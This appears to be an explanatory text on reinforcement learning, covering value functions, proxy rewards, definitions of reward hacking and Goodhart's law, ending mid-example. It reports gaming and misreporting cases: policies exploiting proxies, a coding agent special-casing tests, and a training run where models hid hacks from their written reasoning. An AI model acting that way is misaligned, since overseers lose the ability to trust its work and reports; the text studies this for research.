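# Reward versus value in reinforcement learning and the origins of reward hacking

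## Reward, return and value in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts, the agent's behaviour shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots, and to adjust language models using human judgements of their answers.

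Rewards alone are a poor guide to action because a good move often brings reward only much later. Most reinforcement learning systems therefore also estimate values, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. Bista (2026), in a newer textbook with the same main title, puts confusing the two first in a list of practical pitfalls. The mistake matters because agents are trained to accumulate only reward. If a designer rewards the wrong thing, the agent may accumulate reward in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

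Chess illustrates the difference between reward and value. The natural scheme gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including every position before the end of the game. Losing the queen therefore brings no immediate penalty. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that the player cares about protecting the queen only so far as it helps to win. Losing the queen can still change the value of the position, which here is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, so the position has a value of 0.3. If losing the queen changes those chances to 20% and 70%, the value falls to −0.5, even though the immediate reward is 0. If giving up the queen instead lets the player force checkmate, the value rises to 1.

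### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r, given state s and action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

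The agent's task is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards carry. Discounting keeps the return finite even when the rewards never stop. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

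Discounting also gives an agent a reason to finish a task sooner. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot in a maze that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot does not improve, because escaping after a million steps has the same return as escaping after ten. Either discounting or a reward of −1 for each step in the maze fixes the problem.

Two functions predict the return. The state-value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and follows π after that:

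V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Both V and Q depend on the policy, unlike the reward function. The difference between them is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Under an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage, because taking such an action would improve on the optimum.

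Since the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, values in neighbouring states constrain one another. The Bellman equation states the constraint:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every action, next state and reward. The value of a state is the reward the agent expects on leaving it plus the expected discounted value of the next state. For the optimal policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in s.

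### A corridor with one prize

An agent is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with an exit after square 4. On each step it can move forward, move back or stay put. It receives a reward of 10 for entering the exit, which ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount rate is 0.9.

The optimal policy is to walk straight out. From square 4 the agent collects 10 on its next step, so square 4 is worth 10. Square 3 is one step further away, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Square 2 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and square 1 is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The values increase towards the exit, although every square itself gives a reward of zero.

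These figures hold only for an agent that walks straight out. If the agent is equally likely to move forward or stay put at each step, the values of the same four squares are about 4.98, 6.09, 7.44 and 9.09, even though the rewards are the same. A state's value can also be lower than its immediate reward. In a grid example from Sutton and Barto, one cell gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to the far edge of the grid, where each bump into the wall gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, that cell has a value of only 8.8.

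If we add a side room off square 1 that has no way out and gives a reward of 0.5 on entry and on every later step, entering it is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 at a discount rate of 0.9. Heading for the exit from square 1 is worth 7.29, so the agent should still do that, even though the first step toward the exit gives no reward and the first step into the room gives one immediately. If the room's reward rises to 1 per step, entering it is worth 10 and becomes the best choice. The two choices are equally good when the room's reward is 0.729 per step.

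The room's higher reward also changes what the agent should do in square 2, which does not adjoin the room. Square 1 now has a value of 10, so turning back from square 2 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while carrying on is worth 8.1. From square 3 the agent should still go forward.

Less obvious small changes can have the same effect. If the room still gives 0.5 per step but the discount rate rises to 0.99, the room is worth 50 and the exit about 9.70. If instead the room is removed, the discount rate returns to 0.9, and every reward increases by 2, walking out from square 4 is worth 12 and staying in the corridor forever is worth 20, so the agent never leaves. Adding a positive constant to every reward changes no decision in a task that never ends, because it raises all values equally, but in a task that can end it in effect rewards the agent for continuing.

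### Where rewards and values come from

The reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as part of the environment even when it happens inside a robot's body, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed, since the boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent controls. In practice, somebody writes the reward function or chooses the process that generates it. Sutton and Barto note that designers often find one by trying a signal, watching what the agent learns, and adjusting the signal.

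Nobody hands the agent its values. It has to estimate them, and keep re-estimating them, from the rewards it meets. One simple way is to wait until an episode ends and then move each state's estimate towards the return that actually followed. Methods of this kind go by the name Monte Carlo. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After each step it moves the estimate for the state just left towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached:

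V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old prediction and a slightly better informed one.

An agent walks straight down the plain corridor repeatedly, starting with estimates of zero and a step size of 0.5. On the first walk, no estimate changes until square 4, where the reward is 10, the exit is worth 0 and the old estimate is 0. The error is 10, so the estimate for square 4 rises to 5. On the second walk, the agent receives no reward for stepping from square 3 to square 4, but square 4 now has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for square 3 rises to 2.25.

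| Estimates after | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Walk 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Walk 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Walk 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many walks | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

With each walk, the prize affects the estimate one square further back. The estimate for square 3 rises because of another estimate, even though no reward arrives on that step. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. For a fixed policy and a table of states, the estimates provably converge to the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

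Sutton and Barto use the example of a driver going home to compare Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects it to take 10 more. The trip from the highway takes 23 minutes in total. With a step size of one half, the Monte Carlo method raises the 15-minute estimate by 4 minutes, but only once the driver is home. Temporal-difference learning raises it by 2.5 minutes while the driver is still behind the truck.

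The distinction between reward and value also determines where a designer should put advice. Sutton and Barto warn against giving a chess program small rewards for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. They write that the reward signal is for telling the program "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Knowledge about how to win belongs in the starting policy or the starting estimates of value. A designer who believes that queens matter can begin with a value function that rates positions with a queen highly, and let the results of games revise it. Extra rewards for intermediate progress, known as reward shaping, are not revised by play in this way.

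The warning is a strong default, but it has exceptions. Sutton and Barto report experiments in which an agent with limited time, information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for something other than that goal. They give taste as an example in nature. Animals cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved to seek certain flavours, which works fairly well until the food supply changes.

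### How advantage changes behaviour

An agent with good estimates of Q can act by picking the action with the highest one. Many modern systems adjust the policy directly instead. The policy is then a function with adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and a policy-gradient method nudges θ so that actions which turned out well become more likely. A basic version is

θ ← θ + α(Gₜ − V(Sₜ)) ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

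Moving the parameters in the direction of the last term makes the action just taken more probable. The bracket determines the size of the step and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. The expected return after taking an action is Q, so the bracket is on average Q minus V, the advantage. Actions therefore become more likely when they do better than expected and less likely when they do worse.

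In the example with the side room that gives a reward of 0.5, suppose the agent at square 1 chooses between the exit route (worth 7.29) and the room (worth 5) with equal probability, and always walks straight on once it has left square 1. Square 1 is then worth 6.145, so the exit route has an advantage of 1.145 and the room has an advantage of −1.145. Suppose also that the policy has an adjustable preference for each action and uses the standard softmax formula, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference. With a step size of 0.1, if the agent tries the exit route, one update raises the probability of that route from 50% to about 52.9%. If the agent tries the room instead, the negative advantage lowers the room's probability, so the probability of the exit route also rises from 50% to about 52.9%.

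If V is not subtracted, both returns are positive, so each action becomes more likely whenever it is taken. A single visit to the room would raise the probability of entering it from 50% to about 62%. Visits to the exit route shift the probability further in the other direction, so the average update is the same, but individual updates vary far more. Subtracting V, or any other baseline that does not depend on the action, does not change the average because the action probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline takes from the other actions whatever it adds to one. Sutton and Barto found that a baseline made learning much faster on a small test problem.

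### Tasks that never end

A chemical plant's controller has no final step after which somebody resets the plant and starts again. Discounting is one way to handle such tasks. Another is to drop the discount and rank policies by their average reward per step over the long run:

r(π) = the limit, as h grows, of (1/h) × (expected total reward over h steps)

Suppose the exit of the corridor leads back to square 1. A lap takes four steps and earns a reward of 10, an average of 2.5 per step. The side room gives only 1 per step, so walking laps is the better policy. In the original corridor, staying in the side room was better because the prize came only once.

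In this setting, value is the sum of the differences between each reward and the average reward, which Sutton and Barto call a differential value. In the looped corridor, a step forward that gives no reward is 2.5 below average, so each square must have a value 2.5 higher than the one before it. Here too, the squares near the exit have higher values but give no reward.

Sutton and Barto argue that discounting has no proper role in defining endless tasks once the agent's estimates are approximations, as they are with any neural network. An endless task has no special starting point, so the obvious way to score a policy is to average its discounted returns over all time steps. Each reward then appears once at full weight, once multiplied by γ, once by γ², and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). Because this total is the same for every reward, the discount rate does not affect how policies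 rank. Van Roy accordingly uses average reward when he analyses what happens to an agent whose reward function has some value mixed into it.

### Three meanings of "value"

The word "value" also causes confusion outside the equations. In reinforcement learning it means the value function, a forecast of reward under some policy, and does not imply approval. If a reward function gives reward for breaking windows, its value function is still well defined, and it assigns high values to standing near a window with a brick.

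Human values, unlike value functions, are what people care about, such as honesty or the welfare of their children. If they have a counterpart in the formalism, it is mostly the reward function. Van Roy distinguishes goals that are ends in themselves from goals that are means to an end. Ends belong in the reward function, and means belong in the value function. In ordinary speech, people use "value" for both. They say they value friendship and a good credit rating, though only friendship is plausibly an end in itself.

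A trained model's "values" can also mean the outcomes it tends to pursue across different situations. Neither the reward function nor the value function defines values in this sense. When Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward, they are describing the problem the learning algorithm is supposed to solve. In the policy-gradient update, reward appears only as a multiplier on a change to the parameters. An agent trained that way in the corridor ends up with a high probability of stepping forward in each square, and the number 10 need not appear anywhere in the agent. Experiments are needed to determine whether a more capable system trained by the same kind of update comes to care about the exit, the reward for reaching it, or neither.

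## Proxy rewards and what counts as reward hacking

A designer who wants traffic to flow has to express that goal as a number a computer can calculate at every step. The true reward is the reward function that would express the goal exactly, and the proxy reward is the one that training uses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rise and fall together in ordinary driving, but a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, drivers on the ramps stopped permanently, and commuting times became far worse than under ordinary human driving.

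Reward hacking occurs when a policy does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one. The behaviour was observed before it had this name. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported on an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking among the "concrete problems" of AI safety. In 2022 Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings and saw hacking in five. Skalse, Howe and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed paper devoted to reward hacking before that year. Their own 2022 paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition.

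*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers build proxies for language models from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers. The true reward is unobserved, so researchers who want to measure the gap between it and the proxy have to supply a true reward themselves. One test in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. The true reward is always 1 for the correct answer. The proxy is the same except on questions with a hint, where it is 1 for the hinted answer.

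### Whether a true reward exists

Comparing a proxy with a true reward assumes that a reward function could express what the designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this assumption explicit in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They suppose that people could write their preferences as a program if they had enough time, and that any uncertainty about what the program would be comes from not having written it.

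Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is broader. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions. The hypothesis then holds exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

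- Completeness: given any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

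The first four conditions are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a numerical utility for each whole history. The fifth lets that utility be split into rewards that depend only on the latest step, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step.

Some reasonable-sounding goals violate the independence axiom. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that it at least breaks even on average. Plan A makes one delivery and breaks even. Plan B makes two and loses $1, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm follows its chosen plan or plan C, which makes no deliveries and earns $1. Choosing B now gives an average of one delivery and breaks even, while choosing A gives an average of half a delivery and a profit the firm doesn't need. The firm now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence.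 Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also violate continuity.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that cannot be compared or measured on one scale. Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, citing tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. The two camps disagree more about whether a goal that breaks the conditions is still rational than about the mathematics.

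*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, sometimes no reward function makes those policies, and no others, optimal. In a version of one of the paper's examples, a guard passes two gates and must lock exactly one of them, no matter which. If "lock only the north gate" and "lock only the south gate" are both optimal, then locking and not locking are equally good at each gate, so locking both or neither is also optimal. A suitable reward function does exist if the state records what the guard did at the first gate, because the reward at the second gate can then depend on it.

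Tasks with no suitable reward function are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each setting of some small environments and found such tasks in nearly every setting. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a task or determines that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several reward functions at once removes this limit, because together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

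If we assume there is a single true reward, we are therefore assuming a lot about the designer. The assumption is reasonable when the designer would trade each aim against the others at some rate and the state includes everything those aims depend on. Otherwise, there may be no true reward to compare with the proxy.

### Return as a count of visits

To compare two reward functions across many policies, it helps to separate what a policy does from what it earns. The occupancy measure does this. It gives the expected number of times that a policy π takes each action a in each state s, with later visits discounted:

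μ(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)]

The sum runs over all time steps, and the term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in s and takes a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The expected return J is then

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum now runs over all pairs of states and actions. This is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the visits and the rewards. It gives the same total as adding up discounted rewards over time, but groups the terms by state and action instead of by date. Some authors multiply the visits by 1 − γ so that they sum to one.

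In the corridor from the previous section, with a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that walks straight out steps forward from squares 1 to 4 with discounted counts of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Only the last step earns the reward of 10, so the return is 7.29. An agent that enters the side room and stays there has a discounted count of 10 steps in the room, each worth 0.5, so its return is 5. Changing the reward function changes what each step is worth but leaves each policy's discounted counts the same.

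### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

For example, a cleaning robot might have enough battery to clean one room a day. The table shows the return from each of its three simple policies under the true reward and under two proxies, P and Q.

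| Room cleaned every day | True reward | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Attic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, neither proxy is hackable. Proxy P gives the bedroom and the attic the same value, but switching to a policy with a higher P never lowers the true return.

Suppose the robot can now choose rooms at random, and it switches from always cleaning the bedroom to cleaning the kitchen half the time and the attic half the time. Its return under P rises from 0 to 0.5, while its true return falls from 2 to 1.5, so P is hackable. Q is a much better proxy and ranks the three rooms correctly, but it is also hackable. If the robot switches from the bedroom to cleaning the kitchen 65% of the time and the attic 35%, its return under Q rises from 0.6 to 0.65, while its true return falls from 2 to 1.95. The problem disappears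 only if the proxy gives exactly two-thirds for the bedroom, which makes it the true reward divided by three.

The robot's possible policies form a triangle. Each point is a different set of odds over the rooms, and each corner represents one room. Policies with equal true return lie on a straight line across the triangle, as do policies with equal proxy return, because return is a dot product. Where a true-return line crosses a proxy-return line, there is a wedge of policies with higher proxy return and lower true return than the policy at the crossing point. The wedge is absent only if the lines coincide and both returns rise in the same direction.

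Skalse and colleagues proved that, in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their abstract mentions only the second case, but the theorem allows both. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, are considered. Both sets contain small regions in which the policy can vary in every direction, and the wedge argument works inside any such region.

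For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Gradually changing the true reward towards its opposite produces one. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so the reward function at the first tie is unhackable. Proxy P is an example, since it ties the bedroom with the attic. Such ties may force others. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward function that ties three of the four deterministic policies also ties the fourth.

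The finite case is little help for policy-gradient training, because a softmax policy gives every action some probability and the impossibility result covers the full set of such policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means restricting the policies available or limiting how hard training optimises the proxy. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It ignores how much true return a switch loses, which for Q can be very little, and how likely training is to make that switch. It also treats the two reward functions symmetrically, so a policy with low proxy return and high true return can make a pair hackable, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy.

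### Falling below a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for some familiar range of behaviour, and that a definition should start from this behaviour, which they call the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the base policy is a model of human driving, and for a language model it is the model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. This rules out, for example, the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if at least one policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy.

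Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room on a third of days, for an average true return of 1.67. Proxy P has a correlation of about 0.76 with the true reward. The best policy for P cleans the kitchen every day and earns a true return of 3, more than the base policy's. P is therefore not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although it is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

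The result can depend heavily on the base policy. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the attic look spotless, so the proxy gives 2 for the attic, 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the bedroom. If the base policy cleans the kitchen on 50% of days, the bedroom on 49% and the attic on 1%, the correlation is still about 0.73. Training then sends the robot to the attic every day, and its true return falls from 2.48 to 0, which is reward hacking. But if the base policy cleans all three rooms equally often, the correlation is about −0.65, so the same reward function does not count as a proxy.

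Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In one, the agent sets pandemic restrictions, and the proxy omits political costs. In another, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The third is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The fourth trains a language model using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to stand in for the true reward. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true return below the base policy's.

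Their remedy is to keep the new policy's visits close to the base policy's. They maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) grows quickly when the new policy often visits states and actions that were rare under the base policy. They set λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, so a more closely correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. They also proved a lower bound on the change in true return, which can show that a policy has not fallen below the base policy. The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

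The table gives the median true return over five training runs. It compares a χ² penalty on changes in visits with a χ² penalty on changes in the probability of each action.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
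| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 |

The insulin results show why it matters which states a policy visits. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the probability of each action, but the patient's glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range. For the language model, which produces one response and then stops, the two penalties are identical. The figures use the best penalty strength for each method, but a designer who has only the proxy could not choose that strength by true return.

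*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, and reports better worst-case returns. It also points out that, in both methods, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

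### Loopholes, omissions, tampering and wrong goals

Some loopholes are harmless. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy includes a small bonus for opening doors, and the robot learns to open a few needless ones on its way to the kitchen. It still cleans the kitchen, so under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition no hacking has occurred. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair of rewards is hackable because a robot could open doors all day and clean nothing, but that doesn't mean this robot has done any harm. Under the definition in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), reward hacking occurs wherever the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action, even if no agent ever uses the loophole.

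An error in the reward can even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, where an answer gains probability according to both its advantage and how often the model already gives it. Common but mediocre answers can therefore crowd out rare excellent ones for a long time, and wrongly giving the mediocre answers a low reward can help. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. Whether an error helps depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm, which neither definition of hacking takes into account.

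The base-policy threshold can also be too lenient. If the base policy earns a true return of 1.67 and a flawed proxy leads the robot to clean the bedroom every day, the robot earns 2. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count this as hacking, although the robot could have earned 3. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the best achievable true return as its standard, so this proxy would count as misspecified.

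Marklund and colleagues object that an agent can fall short of the best outcome without doing harm. They instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the outcome worse than this baseline, but not catastrophic. Neither definition of reward hacking provides a scale for severity. Marklund and colleagues create one by adding a second reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the second reference point is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has removed half of the baseline's advantage over that point.

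A proxy may be incomplete but right about everything it includes. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and true reward are unhackable over deterministic policies, because raising the proxy return requires cleaning at least one more counted room, which makes up for any true reward lost by skipping the kitchen. They are hackable if the proxy counts only the attic, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

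Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can lead to a different conclusion about the proxy that omits only the kitchen. Suppose the base policy cleans each room on 90% of days, for an average true return of 2.7. Cleaning only the attic and bedroom is optimal for the proxy but has a true return of 2, so the proxy is hackable. A robot that also cleans the kitchen earns the same proxy return and is not hacking. Both definitions cover simple neglect as well as the exploitation that the word "hacking" suggests.

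In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the reward value. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted reward as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward. They note that other researchers separate tampering from "gaming" a reward that remains intact, but they find the distinction imprecise. If the state includes the sensor's condition, a reward function could in principle penalize interference with the sensor. The tomato robot is a borderline case, since it earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

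Whether the definitions cover tampering depends on what the proxy is. If it is the number the agent receives, overwriting the memory raises the proxy return and may ruin the true return, so both definitions apply. If it is the number the designer's program was supposed to produce, overwriting the memory does not raise it, and Skalse and colleagues' definition may not cover the tampering. The number received is the better choice of proxy because training responds to it. But the base policy will normally never have tampered, so the correlation does not indicate the risk and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound does not apply.

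In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose that in training the corridor's exit is always beyond square 4, and the reward of 10 for reaching it exactly matches what the designer wants. One agent may learn to head for the exit and another to walk forward. Both take the same path in training, so any reward function would give them the same reward. If the designer moves the exit to the other end, the second agent walks away from it and receives no reward.

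Here the proxy and the true reward are the same function, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other, and the pair is unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition either, since any policy that is optimal for the proxy is optimal for the true reward. Taken literally, though, their test for whether hacking has occurred is met whenever a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The agent that walks forward could count as hacking under that test in the new corridor, but so could an agent that had learned nothing. The informal definition excludes both because neither does well on the proxy.

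The same behaviour would count as reward hacking if the reward function were slightly different. If the program had given a reward of 10 for reaching the far end of the corridor instead of the exit, training would have looked identical. After the exit moved, the agent that walked forward would have collected its full reward without doing what the designer wanted. Telling the two failures apart requires knowing what the reward function would return in situations that never came up in training.

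## Why optimising an imperfect score favours its errors

Training searches for policies with a high proxy return. A policy can achieve this by doing what the designer wants or by reaching situations where the proxy overestimates the true reward. More intensive search tends to find larger overestimates, so a proxy that is accurate for ordinary behaviour may be much less accurate for the behaviour that training selects.

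The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this observation to AI systems. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives exams as an example. Results usually reflect what students know, but when the stakes are high enough, some students cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that as the proxy return increases, the true return first rises and then falls. Whether selecting for a high score produces this fall depends on the kind of error in the score.

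### Four forms of the law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus something else, such as noise. Suppose an engineer trains 100 cleaning policies, tests each for a day with an imprecise dust sensor, and keeps the one with the best reading. That policy is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, so its reading overstates how well it cleans. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this as the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to lower the estimate.

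In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal within an ordinary range but not outside it. In the traffic simulator from the previous section, average speed was a good guide to commuting times until the trained policy blocked the on-ramps. This form is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range may contain no sign that the proxy will fail outside it.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. A policy trained on those scores then writes longer answers that are no better.

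Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied one of the company's language models, gives a recent example. In a small training run, separate from any production model, the training signal acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

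Taking a shortcut makes the model more likely to write about shortcuts, but training it not to write about them does not stop it from taking them. Anyone judging this run by the model's written reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, though the evidence comes from small-scale training.

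In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with aims of its own deliberately games the proxy. For example, a coding agent might work out which inputs the automatic tests use and write a program that gives the right output only for those inputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for such strategies, and warned that the regularities they had measured might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy.

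### Picking the best of a hundred

The regressional form is easy to calculate. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question, and a grader gives each one a score S equal to its true quality Q plus an error E. Across answers, Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We keep the answer with the highest score.

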